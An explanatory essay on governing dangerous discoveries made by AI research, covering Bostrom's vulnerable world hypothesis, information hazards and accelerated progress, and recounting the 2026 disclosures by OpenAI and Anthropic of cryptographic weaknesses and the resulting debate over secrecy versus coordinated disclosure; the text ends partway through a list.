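# How to govern the search for dangerous technologies that advanced AI makes possible, and how to tell when one has been found

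## What AI research can uncover and why it is hard to govern

Scientists have long had to decide what to do with knowledge that could hurt people. Physicists faced the question over nuclear fission in the 1930s, and biologists face it whenever work on a disease also shows how to make the disease worse. Advanced AI raises it again on a larger scale, because AI systems now take part in research. They search the literature, write proofs and programs, propose molecules and, in some laboratories, choose and run experiments. Some of what they uncover will be new to everyone, and some of that may be dangerous. Governing the search means deciding who should look for serious new hazards, how to check that a claimed hazard is real, and whom the finder should then tell or stop.

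### Capabilities and findings

AI policy often treats dangerous capabilities and findings as the same thing, but they need different treatment. A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as guiding an untrained person through a cyberattack. A *finding* is knowledge, a design or a method that comes from research, and it remains after the developer withdraws the model that produced it.

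AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a harmless example of how results can outlast the system that produced them. Its public database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). If DeepMind deleted AlphaFold tomorrow, those structures would still be on hard drives all over the world, and a dangerous result would last just as long.

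The distinction between a capability and a finding determines which controls can work. A developer can limit a capability by training the model to refuse, restricting who may use it, or deleting it, but none of these steps retrieves a finding that somebody has already copied. Evaluators can test a model for a known capability before release, but findings turn up one at a time during use, so a model that passed every test may still produce an alarming result months later. Capabilities also affect how long a finding can be kept secret, because it stays secret only while nobody else can reproduce it, with or without a model.

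### The urn of invention

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known account of why a single finding might matter so much. It compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

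Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but says the evidence does not justify confidence that it is false.

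He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to use destructive power | "Safe first strike": whichever side attacks first escapes retaliation |
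| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing slight damage that adds up | "Worse global warming": the climate reacts several times more strongly to emissions than it does |
| 0 | The technology carries a hidden risk, and its users devastate civilization by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter |

Whom to tell about a finding depends a good deal on its type. A type-1 finding is dangerous if it circulates widely, so there is at least a case for quietly giving it to a government. But governments are the actors with an incentive to use a type-2a finding, so telling one of them could start the arms race. Secrecy does not help against type 0, because the researchers themselves set off the harm.

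Type 1 also has a sliding scale, because a more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. Bostrom judges that if five semi-skilled people could produce one small nuclear device with a year's work, that might not amount to a civilizational vulnerability. If the same effort could release an agent that kills billions, it would. A reviewer therefore has to estimate both how much harm a finding could do and how hard it is to use, and an error in either can change the verdict.

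Bostrom's remedy has drawn more resistance than his diagnosis. He holds that general protection against type-1 inventions would require constant worldwide surveillance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that such inventions exist but argues that state surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with them.

### Dual use and information hazards

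Most deep knowledge is *dual use*, meaning it can be used for both benefit and harm. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) notes that relativity and quantum mechanics helped lead to the transistor and many medical advances, but also to the hydrogen bomb. He doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in a 1955 essay that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen (2024) quotes the essay at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* If that is right, a rule against dangerous research will usually forbid some valuable research too, and policymakers have to decide how much of it to give up.

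Knowledge alone may also cause harm, before anyone builds anything. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. Three of the forms he describes bear directly on AI research. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as a blueprint for a bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which can be enough to guide a well-prepared developer without specifics; sometimes it is enough to show that a thing is possible. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which facts are the most potent, even if they are already public. An adversary has to search through a vast number of ways to do harm, and a well-meant list of the worst ones shortens that search.

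An AI company that announces "our model has found a serious weakness in X" tells its readers that the weakness exists, where to look, and that a model can find it, even if the company withholds every technical detail.

### The argument from speed

All of this was true before AI, but AI may change how fast people draw from the urn. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the years since 1925 happening ten times faster. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. This pace is dangerous because people and institutions do not speed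 up along with the technology.

The estimate rests on a standard equation from the economics of growth, in which *A* is the level of technology, *S* is total research effort, and the left-hand side is the rate of progress:

Ȧ / A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 0.75, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β to 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows 4% a year, roughly its past rate, technology improves by λ × 4% ÷ β, or 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times faster, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then grow 40% a year to hold that pace. After ten years, research effort would be about 620 times its starting level.

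Recruiting more people cannot supply that, but AI might. As of early 2025, models were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the stock of chips for running them was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would multiply a workforce of AI researchers 25-fold each year. The conservative scenario assumes only a fivefold yearly increase for the decade after AI research effort matches human effort. That is still about a ten-million-fold increase over the decade, which in the model yields more than 300 years of progress at today's rates.

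Lukas Finnveden reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). If world output doubled in a single year, the economy would be growing about 30 times faster than it does now. If technology sped up by the same factor, a normal century's discoveries would arrive in a little over three years. This arithmetic illustrates what such growth would mean, but the case for expecting it has to come from models like the one above.

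### Slow experiments, and which hazards come first

Critics reply that research takes more than thinking. Cells take time to grow, drug trials take years, and factories have to be built. Nielsen, who takes the dangers seriously, agrees with much of this. He says that science depends on many facts that can only be learned by observation, sometimes over long periods, so even a large number of AIs smarter than Einstein might help less than one would think. He expects very advanced AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks, but he also expects new ones to appear.

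MacAskill and Moorhouse have an answer, but it is weaker than their headline suggests. They add physical labour and equipment to the model with a weight of 30%, and find that to compensate, cognitive effort would need an extra initial jump of about 3.7 times and about 43% faster growth after that. To be safe, they allow for a ten-thousandfold increase in effort over the decade, and their conservative scenario has a ten-million-fold increase. But their equation assumes that more thinking can make up for missing laboratories without limit, which is much of what the critics deny. In a footnote, they try a harsher assumption, that extra researchers soon run out of useful work they can do in parallel. Under that assumption, the ten-million-fold increase speeds up progress only about thirteen times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer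 seems clear".

Laboratories are also changing, though more slowly than software. King, who led early work on robot scientists, describes "self-driving" laboratories that select, run and analyse physical experiments in a closed loop, each within a defined domain. He is openly enthusiastic in his survey, but he says that most scientific AI systems still automate a single task, and he warns against connecting AI reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

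The objection is probably a better reason to expect hazards in a different order than to expect them not to arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. Mathematical claims can be proved without experiments. Using a code-breaking method or a flaw in a widely used program takes only a computer and the text describing it. Hazards of this kind should come first, and the weaknesses in encryption that unreleased AI models found in 2026 are consistent with that. Biology is an intermediate case, because software may propose a dangerous design long before anyone can make it. The delay gives defenders some time, but someone could steal the design in the meantime.

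### Five difficulties for any policy

**Nobody knows beforehand what kind of danger to look for.** Developers can test whether a model helps with hazards already on a list, but the worry about advanced AI extends to hazards nobody has listed. Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He points out that the atomic bomb would once have sounded absurd, since it involves bringing together two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, in the right way. He notes that sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed scenario, but any scenario a person can now describe did not take superhuman intelligence to discover. This difficulty also protects bad arguments from scrutiny. Researchers do have some clues. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, with colour representing danger, and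 supposes that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour. Someone trying to enrich uranium more cheaply, for example, has a fair idea of the dangers the work could lead to.

**Confirming a danger may mean creating it.** In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But calculations for the Castle Bravo test in 1954 were wrong. Scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A reviewer of AI findings faces the same choice between a calculation that may be wrong and a test that may do the harm. In software, confirming a danger is nearly the same as creating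 it, because the most convincing evidence that an attack works is a working attack. Refusing to test also has a drawback, since false alarms then go uncorrected.

**News of a finding reaches attackers as well as defenders.** Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish on it. As Bostrom explains, Szilard could persuade few colleagues without giving the reason for his concern, but giving it spread the idea. Szilard and Albert Einstein then warned the American government, which eventually responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Hiding an idea is also risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

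**Several parties search at once.** In Bostrom's urn metaphor for invention, a crowd of prospectors reaches in for gold, glory and citations. If one laboratory holds back, the discovery is delayed only until another laboratory makes it. Spies helped the Soviet atomic programme, but Bostrom says it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Rivalry also leads careful people to accept greater risks. Bostrom suggests that the designers of the first atomic bomb might have gone ahead even if they had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, because they feared Germany would build one first. Companies that train similar models on similar data may well reach the same findings at nearly the same time, which would make secrecy less useful than it was in the 1940s.

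**AI may produce more findings than people can review.** King looks forward to thousands of AI scientists working together on a single problem. Human expertise grows by a few per cent a year, and readers already struggle with the volume of AI-written mathematics. Having AI review the findings too is a good solution for some purposes, but a program that checks proofs establishes only that a theorem is true. Judging whether the theorem could also be used to break into bank accounts requires knowledge of how the mathematics is used in the world.

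Easing one of these problems often worsens another. Adding reviewers reduces the backlog, but it also means more people know about the findings. Thorough testing reduces false alarms, but it produces working versions of any dangerous technology that turns out to be real. A developer that pauses to consider a worrying result gives its competitors time to publish the same thing.

### Four policies

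There are four competing policies for managing these trade-offs. Supporters of *open search* want researchers to look widely and publish what they find, because they think defenders outnumber attackers and gain more from published findings. Under *danger thresholds*, a developer decides in advance the level of capability at which it must add safeguards or stop. It may also give a powerful model or finding to vetted users before the public, or only to vetted users. This policy depends on tests detecting the danger in time. *Government control* would leave decisions about dangerous findings to the state, which can classify information and compel silence, but may also want any weapon the findings make possible. The last policy is to *slow, stop or reorder* the research itself, for instance by developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. This policy gives the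 most weight to unknown dangers, but it also requires the most cooperation, because rivals would have to hold back together.

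## The weaknesses in encryption that AI models found in 2026

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic showed one set of findings, about a newer family of methods called lattice cryptography, to outside experts and then published it. The two companies reported the other set, about some of the encryption that protects the internet today, to the US government and have kept the details secret. Both disclosures came within one week, and for part of that week even specialist reporters could not tell which findings an official warning referred to.

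### The encryption in use and its replacement

Two computers that have never been in contact can agree on a secret key over an open network, which is how a browser sets up a private connection to a bank. They use public-key cryptography, which depends on mathematical problems that are easy to pose and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest methods, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy while recovering them from the product is hard. Digital signatures, which let a phone confirm that an update came from its maker, depend on problems of the same kind. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed, but a very capable new mathematician, including an AI, might succeed.

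A large quantum computer would break RSA and several other common encryption methods. No such machine exists yet, but an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once one is built. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, warning that adversaries are already recording traffic this way.

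Governments were therefore replacing the old methods before AI gave them another reason to. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, are encryption and signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards body, NIST, has been issuing standards for them since 2024, including ML-KEM, which lets computers agree on shared keys, and ML-DSA, which creates and checks digital signatures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the change. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the accompanying memo gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to switch key agreement on their most important systems, until the end of 2031 to switch signatures on them, and until 2035 to move the rest.

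AI models had also begun to produce results in cryptography before November, including on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on reduced-round versions of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. AES scrambles each block of data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's security margin. An attack on a shortened version can reduce that margin without decrypting anything that the full version protects. Reduced-round results in general therefore do not threaten readers' data, although Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption* asked in its headline whether that data was at risk.

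### From private drafts to publication in November

On 16 November, Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice results to several independent cryptographers and to the US government. The drafts stayed private for about two weeks, but word got out that something was coming. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes what followed. On Saturday 28 November, the *Guardian* reported that leading AI companies were holding back significant cryptographic findings that could upend internet security. Online speculation grew over the weekend, and it grew further on Sunday when a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry announced itself as the Cryptography Incident Review Group, formed to review advances in codebreaking and help people respond to them.

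Anthropic published four papers late on Monday 30 November. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a spot slightly off the grid is simple in two dimensions and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in hundreds. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *structured* lattices, which follow an algebraic pattern. The pattern lets a short key describe a large lattice, which makes the methods efficient, but it also gives attackers something to exploit. *Unstructured* lattices lack the pattern, so methods based on them are slower and may be harder to attack.

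One of the four papers presents a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern and would beat every earlier method on very large lattices. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes the company's view that the attack has no practical consequences for today's systems but is "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future".

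The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, confirms that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best attacks already known, which are far beyond practical reach. The group advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum methods, because breaking the older systems would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It also advised them to choose the highest security level that each application can support, to combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and to design systems so that engineers can quickly replace a method that fails. It asked NIST to standardize a wider range of public-key methods, even at some loss of efficiency. NIST had already chosen one backup, HQC, that does not depend on lattices.

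Anthropic also reported that its models made no progress in attacking any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, or unstructured lattice systems with quantum computers. The review group accepts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. But a failed search is good evidence only if it was thorough, and the group asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks, and how much effort they spent on each.

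A footnote to the assessment mentions another result, which attracted much less attention. Cryptographers had recently used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to find ways of attacking structured lattices with ordinary computers. The hypothesis was that certain basic logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The review group calls the attacks "slightly subexponential", meaning that the computation they need grows a little more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets larger. The group does not estimate how much computation they would need against real systems, and mentions them only to say that Anthropic's result is separate.

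### Why a faster attack can be useless

Cryptographers usually judge an attack by how the computing resources it needs grow as keys get longer. An attack whose needs grow slowly will eventually require fewer resources than one whose needs grow quickly, but perhaps only at key sizes that nobody will ever use.

Suppose, for example, that an old attack on an encryption method takes 2^(0.3n) steps, where *n* is the key size, and that a new attack takes 2^((log₂ n)³) steps.

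| Key size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 2^307 steps | 2^1000 steps |
| 16,384 | about 2^4915 steps | 2^2744 steps |

At the smaller size, the new attack requires about 2^693 times as much computation as the old one. The two require the same amount when *n* is just under 7,000, and above that the new one needs less, by a growing margin. A mathematician would rightly call it a breakthrough, but it would not make a bank with keys of size 1,024 any less safe, and neither attack could be carried out against a bank with keys of size 16,384.

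The growth rates still matter for long-term planning. If the bank doubles its key size from 1,024 to 2,048, the exponent of the old attack doubles from about 307 to 614, while that of the new attack rises only from 1,000 to 1,331. Longer keys therefore add less protection than the bank's engineers had assumed.

Anthropic's attack behaves in much the same way. The review group gives its number of steps as n^(poly(k) · log n), leaving out smaller factors. Here *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, *k* is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is a multiplier that depends on *k*. Written as a power of 2, this has an exponent of (log₂ n)² times the multiplier. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both fix *n* at 256, so (log₂ n)² is 64. With a multiplier of 1, the attack would take about 2^64 steps. Large collections of ordinary computers can already perform that many, although steps on a quantum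 computer take far more resources.

The real multiplier is much larger. The reviewers estimate that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. They call this scale "galactic", and it implies a multiplier well above 15, ignoring the smaller factors. The theoretical advantage also comes from increasing *n*, but the standards reach their higher security levels by adding blocks, which raises *k* and leaves *n* at 256, so the advantage never takes effect.

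The attack is harmless today mainly because one multiplier is so large, and better mathematics might shrink it. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum cryptocurrency project, called the attack's constants galactic too, but added that "history points to large constants melting". The review group expects improvements in the near future and leaves open whether they will ever threaten real systems. Anthropic says it tried to turn the method into a practical threat and could not. This is useful evidence, but it shows only what one company's models could do in late 2026, so it may become outdated. The reviewers used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate the computing resources it needs, so better models may also change that estimate.

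### The December warnings

The rumoured catastrophe had turned out to be a theoretical paper, and for about a day and a half the story seemed to be over. After the papers came out, Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, wrote that it was "incredible how much of a nothingburger this was".

On 2 December, the NSA issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They also called on industry to upgrade quickly.

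The NSA published a separate, more urgent release the same day. The agency called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. According to MeriTalk, the actions the NSA wanted included listing every use of cryptography, writing post-quantum requirements into purchasing contracts, and planning to replace hardware that engineers cannot update. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

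Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found that the guidance accompanying the release told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. This instruction does not show that these methods are broken. The NSA did not say that anyone had weakened them, and none of them is approved for use on the networks in question. It even suggested longer RSA keys, of 3,072 bits, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade.

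Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice that evening. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on social media, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal" (La Nación, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*), but said he could not yet give all the details. The next morning, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

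On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes that article and a similar one in the *Financial Times*. According to these reports, the NSA wanted any further work to be done by a small, closed team that coordinates closely with the agency. The NSA had been testing cryptographic standards with AI for months and keeping the results secret. The *Financial Times* added that the agency was concerned about unpublished work, not the lattice papers. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had made the request weeks before these reports appeared, and before the rumours began. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed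 or denied it when the articles appeared.

On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping people develop new attacks.

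The companies did not mention a request to pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in saying that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP news agency report from 6 December, described this as apparent confirmation that both companies were still testing their models on encryption.

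### Publishing one finding and withholding the other

The lattice papers went through something close to the normal scientific process, but much faster. Outside cryptographers had the drafts for two weeks. The papers became public on 30 November, and by the next day Cloudflare's researchers had published their own analysis and cryptocurrency developers were arguing about which designs to abandon. Drake recommended signatures built on hash functions, which do not use lattices. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, responded by calling for new mathematical foundations for systems that compute on encrypted data. If Anthropic had badly misjudged the resources its attack requires, one of these readers would probably have noticed.

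The public has to rely on the finders and the government for information about the withheld weaknesses. Prince says that Cloudflare received a briefing, so some outsiders know more, but nobody has published an independent assessment.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two sets differently. A galactic attack gives criminals nothing to use, so publishing it does little harm and lets other researchers test the standards harder. A weakness in encryption that people rely on now could help an attacker long before every user has moved to something safer. But this case depends on how practical the secret weaknesses are, which the companies know and the public does not. If they are as remote as the lattice attack, secrecy has prevented little harm and caused a good deal of worry. If somebody could turn them into working attacks within a year or two, the benefit of the delay may far outweigh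 the worry.

### What partial disclosure cost

The most visible harm was alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported on 5 December, when the government and the companies coordinated their messages, that conflicting warnings had rattled markets during the week. Cryptocurrencies were especially exposed because only a digital signature proves who owns a coin.

Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received a draft of the lattice work, tried to calm people on the Monday by writing that he did not believe the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum as they stood. The next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", and why it had been left to "random folks like me" to offer reassurance. His complaint is hard to rebut in the case of the lattice papers, because Anthropic already intended to publish everything. A sentence on the Saturday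 saying that the work did not threaten any deployed system would have given attackers almost no help.

It is harder to reassure people about the secret weaknesses, because each system the companies declare safe narrows the search for the ones they don't. They did declare the post-quantum standards safe in their statement of 5 December, and had a strong reason to, since people needed to know they could trust the replacement. But if they cleared other methods one by one, they would eventually reveal the weak ones by elimination. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where drawing attention to the most dangerous facts helps an adversary find them, and ruling out everything else has the same effect.

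The other harm was confusion about what to do. The lattice papers lowered confidence in the new, post-quantum encryption. The secret weaknesses are in some of the old encryption, and the remedy is to move to the new. A company that confused the two might have postponed that move, against the advice of every official and expert. The agencies made this mistake more likely by announcing discoveries without identifying them, two days after Anthropic published named ones. On the day of the agencies' announcement, Matishak and Martin could not establish whether it referred to the lattice research.

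When the lattice papers came out, their timing also misled many readers into concluding that the weekend's rumours had been empty, and on 2 December Sabin wrote that the rumours had "proved overblown". There is still no public evidence for the wilder rumours, that a company had broken a major cipher such as RSA. But the *Guardian* had reported that AI companies were withholding significant findings, and a week later two of the companies confirmed it. Anthropic's reassurance about its papers was accurate, but people took it to cover everything the companies had found.

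### Earlier migration dates

The disclosures were meant to make organizations replace vulnerable encryption sooner. Several have set earlier dates for replacing it, though some did so for reasons other than the AI models' findings.

| Organization | Target for post-quantum encryption | Date of the announcement or report |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2029, as a recommended deadline | March 2026 |
| US federal agencies | 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, 2035 for the rest | June 2026 |
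| Ethereum Foundation | Mid-2028 for the network's base layer | 1 December 2026 |
| Cloudflare | 2027 | 4 December 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner | 5 December 2026 |

Google and the federal government set their dates months before the disclosures, with quantum computers in mind. Drake said on 1 December that the foundation had already brought the Ethereum target forward. The disclosures therefore had their clearest effect on the last two rows. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they had expected to finish "several years out", so their new date is a large change. It is also evidence about the threat, because rebuilding a company's encryption in months is expensive, and the two organizations that know most about the weaknesses have decided that it is worth the money. Cloudflare's move is some evidence too, given how much of the internet's traffic passes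 through its network. These decisions show that the companies take the threat seriously, but not how large it is.

Federal agencies did not get a new deadline that week. The joint statement of 2 December said that the administration had "further accelerated" its effort, and the NSA pressed the operators of classified networks to hurry, but Matishak and Martin still gave the dates set in June. Most organizations will find the change harder than an AI company does. Many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, so engineers have to update each one separately, and some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life. A new deadline would not protect data that adversaries have already copied, because those copies remain under the old encryption.

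### What outsiders still cannot check

Nobody outside the group that was briefed knows which algorithms the secret weaknesses affect. The companies have ruled out only NIST's post-quantum standards. They also haven't made public how much the weaknesses reduce the cost of an attack. A "weakness" might bring an attack close to what a government could afford, or it might be another improvement that leaves an attack far beyond anyone's reach. Because the word covers both cases, experts could truthfully say on 3 December that there was no evidence of cracked encryption, and the companies could truthfully announce weaknesses two days later.

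The official reassurances are also narrower than they sound. The agencies denied an "immediate and widespread" threat, which doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few targets or a widespread one later. The companies said that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Neither statement includes an estimate of how long the public has. Because the companies will not give the dates of discovery, outsiders cannot work out how much of the defenders' head start has already gone, or whether "promptly" meant days or months.

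OpenAI and Anthropic say that they found weaknesses "separately", but it is not clear whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find them too, and secrecy will not last long. If they found different ones, there may be many more to find. Either way, rivals who read the statement may have learned from it that models of this generation can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

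Hours before Anthropic released its papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson requested a classified briefing from the two companies, CISA, NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on whether advanced models could break encryption and what agencies would need to protect federal networks. Bill Wright, who handles government affairs for the data-storage company Everpure, told MeriTalk that the request pointed to a broader need for a formal, government-wide process to evaluate, disclose and respond to weaknesses that AI uncovers. In November and December, the companies and the agencies had decided what to disclose, and when, by consulting one another. The one panel of independent cryptographers formed to review such findings has published an assessment of the lattice attack, but not of any of the weaknesses that led to the government's warning.

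## The case for open search and publication

Many supporters of open search work in cryptography or computer security, where secrecy has a long history of failing to protect people. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts that even critical military communications once relied on hiding how a system worked, but that security researchers now broadly agree that openness often protects a system better. When designers hide how a system works, they lose the help of outsiders who would have reported its flaws, and attackers who work out the design have no reason to tell anyone.

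### Trust through repeated attack

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) applied this thinking to AI two days after the NSA's December warning about encryption. Shafi Goldwasser is a mathematician at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She writes of Anthropic's lattice papers, "Rather than fearing such discoveries, we should welcome them." In her view, an encryption method earns confidence only by withstanding rigorous attacks.

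A public attack on a cryptographic method is a better test than a private one, because other cryptographers can judge how good the attack was and try to improve it. Capable AI models make the test harder, so a method that withstands their attacks deserves more trust.

The timing may be good too. In July 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green said that because the world is in the middle of replacing its public-key encryption, there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Engineers can drop a weak method more easily before they have built it into billions of devices. Green's condition was that AI must not undermine all the hard mathematical problems that encryption relies on at once.

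Goldwasser opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. But she does not want researchers to publish everything immediately. She calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to respond.

OpenAI and Anthropic defend their testing on the same principle, that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They have kept their methods secret, which her essay allows for. But the secrecy also delays the benefit she describes, because other cryptographers cannot use those methods to test the replacements.

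### Why supporters distrust secrecy

The argument that adversaries search too is most convincing for flaws in things people already use. A weakness in today's encryption exposes its users whether or not a friendly researcher finds it, and nobody can repair it until somebody does. If honest researchers stop looking, the first person to find it is more likely to be an attacker. The argument is weaker for a new pathogen, which threatens nobody until someone works out how to make it, so a well-meant search could create the danger.

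Supporters also doubt that restrictions slow the people they are meant to stop. The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, criticized a government directive that restricted an advanced model. It says that sophisticated adversaries had already combined several models into capable systems, and that the defenders who lost access may be less able to build a substitute.

Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the secret. An intelligence agency that learns of a weakness in encryption can get it fixed or use it to read other people's messages, and outsiders may never find out which it chose. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals. The government imposed export controls, proposed back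 doors that would let officials read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The government's own codebreakers were using openly published work at the time. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) recalls hearing that many NSA cryptographers in the 1990s kept his book *Applied Cryptography* by their desks, although the agency did not let them cite it. He says the NSA both used and feared the book because it made academic cryptography understandable to non-mathematicians.

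### How coordinated disclosure works

Few supporters of openness in computer security would publish a serious flaw on the day they found it. They have a procedure, coordinated disclosure, that gives defenders a head start and still ends in publication:

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the software, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem.
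2. The finder sets a deadline for publication, or agrees one with the vendor.
3. The vendor writes and tests a fix, called a patch, and sends it to users.
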